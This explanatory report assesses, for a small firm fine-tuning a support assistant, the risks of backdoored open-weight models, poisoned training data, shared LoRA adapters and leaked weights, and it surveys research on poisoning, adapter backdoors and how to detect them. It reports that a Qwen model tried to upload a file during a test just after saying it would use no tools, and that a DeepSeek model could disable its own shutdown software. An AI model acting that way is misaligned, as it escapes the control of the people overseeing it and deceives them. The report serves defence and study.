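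Luria's conclusion that the weakness is in the weights is convincing, because Hirundo ran the model itself and kept everything else the same. The study can't settle whether anyone put the weakness there on purpose, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that Hirundo acknowledges this in its own appendix. The experiment covered one model and one programming task, which Hirundo picked from 11 because it had shown the clearest gap. By 1 November, nobody outside the company had published a replication. Hirundo also offers a modified version of the model as a fix.

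The gap was also smaller than in the laboratory backdoors, which often switched a model from almost always behaving to almost always misbehaving. Qwen3-Coder wrote a lot of bad code for everybody and somewhat more for some customers. A saboteur might want such a modest, deniable effect, but political training that affects unrelated work could also produce it. The effects of political training are easy to observe. In a test by Interpretic AI, another Qwen model censored its answers to 98 of 113 sensitive political questions in Chinese. Interpretic publishes a modified model, which may give it an interest in the result, but academic researchers had already found that Chinese models refuse such questions more often than models developed elsewhere.

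A different incident in October at first looked much more like spying. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reported that a new Qwen model from Alibaba had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a security test, just after stating in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's closed test environment blocked the attempt. Cohere is a Canadian developer that competes with Alibaba, which was not immediately available for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

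Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that the file was a short placeholder text, that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and that the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere ran it again. Outside researchers thought the behaviour was probably left over from training. Developers train agents by rewarding them in thousands of simulated work environments, and if Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default. Sizov (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, adds that critics accused Cohere of steering the model towards the behaviour while investigating it. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang conceded that intent is hard to determine and said that his company's own models also develop odd behaviours.

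The leftover-habit explanation is the most plausible, but even if the cause was harmless, the upload would have gone through on a machine with normal internet access. Weights can't open a network connection by themselves, so a model can send data out only if the software around it provides a way. Pennywort is safer here because its assistant has only a few booking tools.

Other tests point to weak safeguards. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI safety group found DeepSeek's latest model better controlled than earlier versions, but still able to disable software meant to shut it down and to follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. These faults are worrying in an agent, but they can occur without a hidden trigger.

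The public evidence for political bias in Chinese models is strong, and the evidence that some of them have weak safeguards is reasonable. The evidence that some write less secure code for certain customers is suggestive and should be independently replicated. None of this establishes that a developer planted a backdoor, but it doesn't rule out backdoors in Chinese models or any others.

### What the publisher's name can tell a buyer

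Pennywort's developer can't inspect the weights for hidden behaviour, so she has to judge the people who supply them. Knowing who published a model mainly helps her rule out strangers. She can use a hash to check that a copy matches the original developer's release, but not to check a version that a volunteer has compressed or retrained, because even legitimate changes to the weights change the hash. If she uses such a version, she has to trust the volunteer as well as the original developer.

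A famous developer has a reputation to lose and many users who might notice something odd, but it may still have a dishonest employee or have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Well-known developers also publish few safety test results, at least in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found a published safety result for only 31. Nine of those 31 had results at or before launch. The developers may have done more tests in private, and the review can't show that Western companies do better because it didn't cover them.

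A model's national origin can be hard to establish. Luria notes that the coding tool Cursor and the legal software company Harvey both built models on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that Thomson Reuters' in-house model descends from Qwen. A firm that avoids Chinese publishers may therefore get Chinese weights under a Western name. For a chat assistant that handles guesthouse bookings, an original Qwen release is probably safer than an unknown volunteer's copy of an American model. In either case, a strict limit on refunds, enforced outside the model, still works if the weights turn out to be bad.

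## How much poisoned training data does it take?

Laboratory attacks have needed surprisingly little poisoned data. Researchers have planted backdoors with 250 documents among billions of words of general text, and with 50 to 90 rows in a fine-tuning dataset. Adding more clean data barely helped. An attacker still has to get the bad rows into the dataset, and how hard that is depends on where the firm gets its data.

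### Who can write to the training data

A small firm has five likely sources of training data, and different people can write to each.

| Source | Who can write to it | What stands in an attacker's way |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The uploader, any contributors, and anyone who takes over the uploader's account | The firm has to pick that dataset |
| Scraped web pages | The owner of each page; on open sites, almost anyone | The firm has to collect that page, and moderators may undo the change |
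| Customer logs | Customers write the questions, staff write the answers | Customers don't control the answers |
| Contractors | Everyone who writes or labels examples | Contracts and spot checks |
| Text generated by another model | Whoever trained or instructed that model | The firm has to choose that model |

Public datasets are probably the easiest to poison, because a stranger can write both the question and the approved answer. Li and colleagues note that organisations typically get instruction data from crowdsourcing or open-source communities, where vetting is difficult. Scraped pages can also be cheap to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 review of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for about $60. The attack works because LAION-400M is a list of links to 400 million captioned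 images, and its publishers don't control what those links will lead to later.

Pennywort's support log is harder to poison because the model learns to reproduce the answers, which a hostile guest can't easily supply. The risk is much higher if an attacker gets a staff login, or if the developer also trains the model on the guests' messages.

### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, since developers train them on far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

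Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly worse text.

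The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The researchers then continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time teaching it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

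### Does the same hold for fine-tuning?

The study's fine-tuning experiments matter more to Pennywort. In one set, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the size Pennywort can afford, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned rows whether there were 1,000 rows of clean data or 100,000. One model they examined closely had trained on 1,000 rows, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it wasn't.

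The clearest counts come from GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. They trained it to switch to German using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rows. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned rows. Ninety rows are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The researchers also fitted a formula to these results. It has the number of poisoned rows needed for a given success rate growing roughly with log(log n), where n is the size of the dataset. The value of log(log n) hardly changes across the dataset sizes a small firm would encounter. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact formula.

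The number of poisoned rows matters more than their percentage, because clean rows mostly don't cancel them out, probably because the trigger never appears in clean rows. A rule such as "no more than 1% bad rows" is a poor safeguard. In a dataset of 20,000 rows, it would allow 200, more than twice as many as the GPT-3.5 attack needed. A firm also can't make a doubtful public dataset safe by mixing in plenty of its own good data.

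The number of poisoned rows needed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. On 1,000 rows, lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisoned rows needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. A lower learning rate is a mild defence, but the model also learns everything else more slowly.

### What the count leaves open

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours that wouldn't help an attacker steal from a guesthouse. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that larger models and more complex behaviours may not follow the same pattern. The Llama experiment partly addresses this concern, since it removed a model's refusals. An assistant that issues wrong refunds only under certain conditions would have more to learn and might need more poisoned examples.

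A backdoor may also not survive later training. When the researchers put all the poisoned rows at the start of fine-tuning and clean rows after them, the backdoor had almost vanished after 100,000 clean rows. In another test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, which a victim wouldn't. Fine-tuning is also usually the last training a small firm's model gets, so no later training would weaken the backdoor.

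Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting into the dataset at all, and the defender can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. This is a fair point about large developers with staff to inspect the data, but it applies less well to a firm that downloads a dataset and starts training the same day. Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of poisoning web pages.

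### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker may not need a trigger if the poisoning affects every request of one kind. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned rows to 1,000 clean ones and trained a model to mention a chosen thing, such as a particular country, whenever it wrote a poem, but to behave normally on other tasks. The same method might make an assistant recommend one company's products.

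The tests covered 12 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, with 16 variants of the attack on each. With the most effective variant for each model, 11 of the 12 inserted the chosen content more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The average over all variants was 38.8%, and it fell to 22.0% and 12.3% on two other writing tasks. The content leaked into unrelated tasks less than 0.5% of the time on average, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point, so ordinary tests would have missed this attack too.

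The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA but only 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which should worry firms that train adapters. Sun and colleagues think that LoRA concentrates the poisoned signal in a small number of weights, whereas full fine-tuning dilutes it. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the gap, given what Souly and colleagues found. Training the model on the questions as well as the answers cut the attack's average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. The drawback for Pennywort is that this defence would give guests' messages more influence over the model.

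The researchers made the attack fairly easy by training on the data six times, so that the poison could take full effect, and by testing no filters. They also overstate how well the poison was hidden when they describe the poisoned rows as indistinguishable from clean ones. Half of the variants printed the chosen word in capital letters, and half repeated it five times in each answer, so a person who read such a row might well have noticed it.

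### Can software find the bad rows?

Several research groups have built filters that look for poisoned rows before training begins. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, measure how each row would change the model. For every row they calculate the gradient, the set of adjustments that the row would make to the model's output layer, and find its 16 strongest independent directions. If p_j is the share of the total strength in direction j, the row's score is

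H = −(1 / log 16) · Σ p_j log p_j

The score is 0 when one direction accounts for everything and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned rows tend to score higher, which the researchers think is because they train the model on the ordinary task and the hidden association at once. The filter sets a threshold based on the spread of scores in the dataset and removes every row above it.

Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of attack on four question-and-answer datasets, with 10% of the rows poisoned. The filter caught every poisoned row in all 16 tests, and the attacks then failed completely. It also caught every row of an attack the researchers had designed to evade it. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per row on a 7-billion-parameter model, so Pennywort's 20,000 rows would take 7 to 17 minutes on comparable hardware.

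The filter's weakness is that it also removes clean rows. On WebQA, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, its published accuracy scores imply that between 42% and 46% of the rows it removed were clean. When WebQA contained no poison, the filter still removed about 11% of the rows, compared with less than 1% for each of the other three datasets. Real support conversations are varied and untidy, so the filter's results on them may well be closer to those on WebQA.

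The second, more important limitation is that every attack in the study had a trigger, and every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a link. A plain text search for unfamiliar links would also have found those rows. Nobody has shown that the filter works on poisoning without a trigger, such as Sun and colleagues', where the answers vary and the questions contain nothing unusual.

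A filter can stop an attack even if it misses some poisoned rows. GraCeFul, an older method that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, missed between 35 and 39 of the 340 poisoned rows in WebQA, but the attacks still failed. That fits the finding that an attack needs a minimum number of rows.

### Reading a sample by hand

Pennywort's developer can also read some of the rows herself. Suppose the dataset has N rows, k of them are bad, and she picks n at random. The chance that she picks at least one bad row is approximately

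1 − (1 − k/N)^n

If 90 of 20,000 rows are bad, a random sample of 200 has about a 59% chance of including at least one of them (1 − (1 − 0.0045)^200). To raise that chance to 95%, a reviewer would have to read about 660 rows, perhaps a day's work. If only 10 rows are bad, a sample of 200 has less than a 10% chance of including any, and the reviewer would have to read more than 5,000 rows to reach 95%.

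She must also recognise a bad row when she sees it. If she recognises only half of the bad rows she sees, the 59% falls to 36%. An odd phrase or a link to an unknown website is easy to notice, but a polite answer that gives the wrong cancellation policy is hard to notice unless she knows the correct policy.

She usually has some idea where the problem might be, and random sampling works best when she has none. She should spend much more time on rows from a stranger's dataset than on replies written by a colleague. She should therefore record the source of each row, which some AI standards also cover. If one source turns out to be bad, she can then remove all of its rows and retrain.

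### Bad examples that nobody planted

Training data can also do harm without an attacker. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on insecure code. When asked about topics unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

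Later studies have reproduced the effect, but their estimates of how common it is differ. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Another study of open-weight models found rates well below 1%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). On these results, an 8-billion-parameter model looks fairly safe.

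Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, published in November 2026, is less reassuring. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers showing the behaviour. If the share rises from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.5. The average ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. Qwen3-8B, which Pennywort could easily run, scored 0.236.

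Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of bad examples. Schreiber and Goldstein worked mainly with code, whereas the benchmark also included wrong advice, such as incorrect financial information. On the eight questions from the original discovery, Domingues and colleagues found no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but 18% after training on the financial data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper on correcting such models, reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. A support assistant learns from advice, so the results on advice are closer to Pennywort's situation than those on code.

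The exact figures are uncertain because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability rather than misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. An apparently rapid recovery after retraining on good examples largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

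These experiments used datasets full of bad answers, so a support log with a few mistakes is a much milder case. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on good answers to the same questions, misalignment barely rose, although harmless data can still weaken a model's refusals. Pennywort's developer therefore has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to discard wrong and rude replies. She can also save several checkpoints during training and use the earliest one that performs the task well enough. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

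### Traits that pass through another model's text

If 20,000 conversations are too few, the developer might ask another model to write more. That risks subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They throw out anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

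Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. With LoRA, it was strongest at intermediate ranks and largely depended on using the same system prompt for the student in training and in use. In one test, a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the prompts matched, but only to 12.9% when the developer's prompt was missing in use.

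These conditions are easier for a small firm to meet than they sound. Pennywort trains a LoRA adapter at rank 16, well within the range where Nief and colleagues saw the effect. A sensible developer also uses the same system prompt in training and in use, because the assistant works better that way.

Other replications suggest that the effect is real but uneven. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original findings, but the effect's strength varied between traits and tasks, and one model showed almost no effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a 2026 paper that proposes a countermeasure, found transmission in all eight of its new tasks. Its countermeasure identified and prevented the transmission without harming performance, but the traits it tested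 were preferences for animals.

Reading the generated text doesn't reveal whether it will pass on a model's preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference passed on even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal.

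A fondness for wolves would be harmless in a booking assistant, but the original experiments also transmitted misalignment. A firm that generates training data with a stranger's "uncensored" model can't tell from the text what other traits the model is passing on. Pennywort can largely avoid the problem by training on answers its own support staff wrote, though this may leave it with a smaller dataset.

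## Are shared adapters safe to build on?

Shared adapters are usually not worth the risk if the firm could train its own. Researchers have put backdoors into adapters without hurting their ordinary performance, and methods for finding these backdoors work well on some base models and badly on others. Borrowed adapters also tend to improve a model less than a firm might hope.

### Why adapters are a separate problem

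Pennywort's developer can get her base model from a well-known company, but many adapters come from people she has never heard of. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRATK* that complete models without a proven track record rarely attract many users. People are more willing to try a stranger's adapter because it is a small file that they can switch off again. Li and colleagues add that it is hard to find hidden behaviour by inspecting an adapter's weights directly.

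Merging can also hide an adapter's origin. Anyone can merge an adapter into a base model and upload the result, which looks like any other checkpoint. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a way to condense several adapters into one, warns that merging makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to particular data or to the adapters' creators. A firm that downloads a merged model may be running several strangers' adapters without knowing it.

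An adapter that has not been merged into the base model is easier to check for backdoors, because the developer can run the model with and without it to see what changes. If the base model is trustworthy, any backdoor must be in the adapter.

### What the attacks achieved

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, which are messages written to hijack an AI system. The backdoored versions were meant to let through any injection that contained a trigger. An adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples and 546 clean ones let through every such injection in the test. Its accuracy on ordinary messages was 95.7%, the same as a clean adapter's. An attacker using the trigger would therefore get past a filter that the firm had installed for protection.

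A larger model was easier to attack. With 15 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 31% on the small model and 96% on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Attacks also succeeded more often on adapters with a higher rank. With 25 poisoned examples, they worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32. These results all come from one task with two possible answers, so they're weak evidence about adapters that write whole replies.

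An attacker who wants to tamper with a popular adapter usually doesn't have the data its maker used. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, a paper by Chen, Sun and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium, showed that the attack can work without that data. According to Li and colleagues, the attack had a high success rate on six public adapters, and the backdoors went off by accident much less often than with earlier methods. This makes them harder to notice, because accidental activations are one of the few things that might alert a user. An altered copy could therefore do its advertised job and still be dangerous.

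Liu and colleagues studied how such a backdoor might spread. They trained the backdoor once, then merged it with several useful adapters without further training. Each merged adapter kept both the backdoor and its useful skill, so users would have a good reason to download it and recommend it to others.

### Combining adapters

Developers sometimes combine adapters to give a model several skills at once. The simplest way is to add up their corrections to each matrix:

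W′ = W + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is one adapter's correction, and each λ sets that correction's weight. Testing the adapters one at a time doesn't show how the model will behave when they are added together. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) found that adapters which each look safe can weaken a model's safeguards when combined. A developer therefore has to test the exact combination she plans to use. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, and ten adapters make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

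Combining adapters can damage a model even without an attacker. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four benign adapters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at full strength. The model's score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on a maths test and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a coding test. Halving the strength of each adapter brought the maths score back to 70.5%, but the coding score only to 56.1%.

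A rerun included a fifth adapter whose hub page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1. Its configuration file named the older Llama 3 as its base, and the maths score dropped from 61.5% to 38.1%. Reading the configuration file would have caught the mistake, but a quick trial wouldn't have, because the adapter's effect on ten short prompts had looked normal.

### Finding a backdoor through behaviour or weights

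A defender can run an adapter and watch what it does, or examine its weights without running it. Lelle tried both. For the behavioural test, he put about 20 different phrases in front of test messages and checked whether any of them changed the adapter's verdict unusually often. For the weight test, he calculated the typical size of the correction to each matrix,

s = ‖BA‖ / √(d · k)

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and d and k are the numbers of rows and columns. He then measured how much s varied across the model's matrices. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it varied more in backdoored adapters than in clean ones.

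In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 20 measurements of each adapter's weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary to review. One version of the summary described the changes to the weights, and the other compared the base model's next-word predictions with and without the adapter on six ordinary tasks.

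| Method | Backdoored adapters caught | Clean adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with phrases (Lelle) | All 30 if a probe resembled the trigger; 25 or 26 if none did | 0 of 4 |
| Variation in size of changes (Lelle) | 30 of 30 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model; on the 7-billion one, at most 9 of 19 with any similar measure | 0 of 4 on each model |
| Classifier on weights (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 50 of 50 in each of three model families | 0 of 50 in each family |

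The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Lelle set each alarm threshold at the highest score among his four clean adapters, so none of the four could set it off. A clean adapter from a later experiment scored 0.031 on one of the behavioural measures, above the threshold of 0.025. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their classifier on the same two kinds of trigger they had trained it on. Even with no false alarms on fifty clean adapters, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%.

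Methods that inspect weights transfer poorly between base models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the random starting values used in training affected Lelle's measure more than the poisoning did. Even on the small model, his threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each model family.

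The two studies also reached different conclusions about what to look for. Lelle got the best results from the size of the changes and found that their concentration in a few directions was of little use. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found concentration more informative than size. Their models and backdoors were different from Lelle's, and their classifier covered fewer parts of the model, so both findings may be right for the adapters tested. Neither study has found a reliable sign of backdoors in general.

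Probing transferred better. A threshold from the 1.5-billion-parameter model flagged all six backdoored adapters on the 7-billion one without any adjustment, and the method also caught all three on a small Llama model. But these tests reused the original trigger. When Lelle switched to a trigger made mostly of common words and removed every related probe, one measure scored a clean adapter higher than two of the three backdoored ones. The Qwen and Llama models had also learned to react to different words in the same trigger phrase, so probes that work on one model may miss the backdoor on another.

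Bulut's comparison of outputs doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger, because the backdoor left traces in the model's predictions on ordinary tasks. This is the most promising result for a small firm. However, the model had only 270 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Pennywort's, and the main backdoor only made generated code contact the wrong web address.

### Filtering messages while the model runs

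Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, take a different approach: they let the firm use a suspect adapter but block messages that seem to contain a trigger. Their filter watches what happens in matrix A, where the adapter first processes a message. A trigger tends to cause a sharp spike at a few words. The filter monitors the 5% of places in the adapter that are steadiest on ordinary text, and gives each message the score

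S = average of (s_m − μ_m) / σ_m

where s_m measures the spike at place m, and μ_m and σ_m are the average and standard deviation of that measure on 40 clean prompts. It rejects messages with unusually high scores.

In tests on 75 adapters for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the filter rejected 98.49% of messages with a trigger and passed 96.59% of ordinary ones. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and checking each message took 30 milliseconds on a powerful server. The adapter has to stay separate from the base model, because merging them hides the signal the filter uses.

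The false alarms would be a nuisance. If one guest message in 10,000 contained a trigger, the filter would reject about 340 ordinary messages to catch it. Pennywort could send rejected messages to its support desk, but staff would have to answer about one message in every 30.

Obidov and colleagues also tested whether further training on clean examples would remove the backdoors. On average, it cut the share of triggered messages that set off the backdoor from 97.36% to 9.09%, which is encouraging for a firm that wants to continue training a borrowed adapter on its own data. But the results were uneven. In one test, a Llama 3 model that had answered fewer than 3% of harmful requests without the trigger answered 52% after the clean training, with or without the trigger.

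### What a small firm could run today

Pennywort's developer could calculate Lelle's weight statistic in about a second, but she would need several clean adapters of the same rank for the same base model to compare it with. For the classifier, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model family, and a firm that can train that many could train its own adapter instead of using a shared one.

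She could use probing, but it suits a filter with two possible answers better than an assistant that writes free text. Obidov and colleagues' filter has to read values inside the model as it runs, so she would probably need to modify the software that serves the model.

Comparing outputs is the most practical option. She could run the model with and without the adapter on a few dozen ordinary requests, then ask a strong AI model to list any changes that the adapter's description doesn't explain. She should also read the differences herself, because a weak AI reviewer can miss backdoors. In Bulut's experiments with full fine-tunes, a smaller open-weight model reviewed the weight summaries of 47 backdoored models and flagged none. A clean result would be only mild reassurance, because none of these four studies tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked and tried to evade it.

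### Does the lack of victims settle the matter?

These are small laboratory studies of adapters built for experiments, often on tiny models and narrow tasks. As with full checkpoints, there appears to be no public record of a victim. A criminal could more easily hide an ordinary malicious program in an adapter saved in a pickle-based format.

This is a good reason not to spend much on adapter scanners, but a weaker reason to trust a stranger's adapter, because the detection studies don't measure how many adapters on public hubs have a backdoor. The firm also doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk if it can easily avoid it.

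Training an adapter takes little computing power. The experiments in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) covered four base models, five datasets and four settings, or 80 combinations for each training method, all on a single cloud GPU. Good training data is harder to get, so a firm that has none for a particular skill has the most reason to use a shared adapter.

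### When borrowing is worth it

Shared adapters are often disappointing. Aharon and colleagues used Hugging Face's search to sample 80 adapters for two popular models and applied two basic checks: whether the adapter named the right base model, and whether it changed that model by more than a negligible amount. Only six passed both. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base. The sample shows what a developer in a hurry is likely to pick from the search results. It doesn't show that most public adapters are broken, because many of the 41 would work properly on the model their makers intended.

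Adapters that passed the checks were not necessarily useful. Aharon and colleagues tested their four sound Llama adapters individually, in six pairings of adapter and test, and found only one clear improvement, of one percentage point. Four adapters are too few to judge a whole hub, and a maths adapter for another model raised that model's score by 2.9 points. Still, a firm should measure an adapter's benefit before accepting any risk.

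Pennywort has little reason to use a shared adapter, because it has its own conversations to train on and a shared adapter would not include its cancellation policy. A backdoor could also do more damage at Pennywort because its assistant can issue refunds. Training its own adapter removes one unknown supplier, but the risks in the base model and the data remain.

Borrowing an adapter makes more sense for a firm that needs a skill it has no data for, such as replying in a less common language. The adapter should come from the base model's developer or another organisation the firm can identify and contact, and it should measurably improve the exact base version the firm uses. The firm should keep the adapter separate from the base model so that it can compare outputs with and without it and remove it easily. An adapter from an unknown account is acceptable for an experiment on a machine that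 holds no passwords or customer data, but it's a poor choice for a security filter or any assistant that can spend money.

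## What is lost if the tuned weights leak?

For most small firms, the worst loss is private data that the model has memorised. Anyone can already download the base model, so a thief gains only what the firm's training added. That can include the value of the firm's investment, traces of its training data, and a dangerous ability or a weakened safeguard. Dangerous abilities and weakened safeguards matter a great deal for a few firms and very little for the rest.

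Anyone who steals Pennywort's 90-megabyte adapter can reproduce the whole tuned model, because the base model's weights are publicly available. The assistant keeps working after the theft, so the firm may never find out.

### What a rival or an attacker would gain

The computing that went into the adapter is cheap to repeat. The valuable part is the 20,000 conversations, which the support desk wrote and the developer had to clean. A rival with the adapter would get an assistant that sounds like Pennywort's support desk and quotes its policies, but not the bookings, the tools or the customers. That would be a modest loss for Pennywort, but a firm whose product is the model itself, such as one that paid specialists to write its training examples, would lose much more.

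A stolen copy also lets an attacker practise in private. Pennywort can log the messages that visitors send to its live assistant, limit how many they send and block anyone who behaves oddly. Someone with a private copy can try as many messages as they like, then send the live assistant only the ones that worked.

### How much training data can outsiders recover?

Language models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data word for word, more often when a piece appears many times. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured this for fine-tuning in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a training set of 75,000 examples, some once and others up to 50 times. They then trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for four small models, with three passes over the data.

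In their tests, the attacker could only send messages to the model, but already knew the text that came just before each address or number. The table shows how many repeats it took before a model output at least half of the details. The researchers tried 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 repeats.

| Model | Ordinary training | With clipping | With clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
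| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Clipping limits how far any one example can move the weights in a training step. Adding random noise as well makes the training differentially private, which means that it satisfies

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here M is the training process, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one example, S is any set of possible results, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is small, the finished model reveals little about whether any particular example was in the data. VaultGemma's developers trained it this way from the start, which may be why it held up better than the others.

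With clipping and noise, the attacks recovered nothing from any of the four models, even at 50 repeats. This is better than the mathematical guarantee. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5, which allows the probability of a result to differ by a factor of e^5, or about 148, with or without a given example. For a detail that appears in 50 examples, the factor rises to e^250. The result therefore covers only the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack might recover something. Clipping and noise also reduced performance, by an amount that varied between models.

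The experiment exaggerates the danger to Pennywort in one respect, because the models' ordinary work included picking personal details out of a text and printing them, which a booking assistant rarely has to do. But the models were much smaller than Pennywort's, and larger models tend to memorise more. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested models of different sizes from one family and recovered 6 real email addresses per run from a model with 160 million parameters and 263 from one with 1.4 billion. Those addresses came from the models' original training data, so the exact ratio may not carry over to fine-tuning.

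*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), by contrast, found LoRA fine-tuning highly resistant to data extraction, even under a loose definition of memorisation. Its attacker started without any of the training text, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Someone who already knows part of a customer's record has a better chance of extracting the rest than a stranger who asks the model for secrets at random, who will usually get nothing useful.

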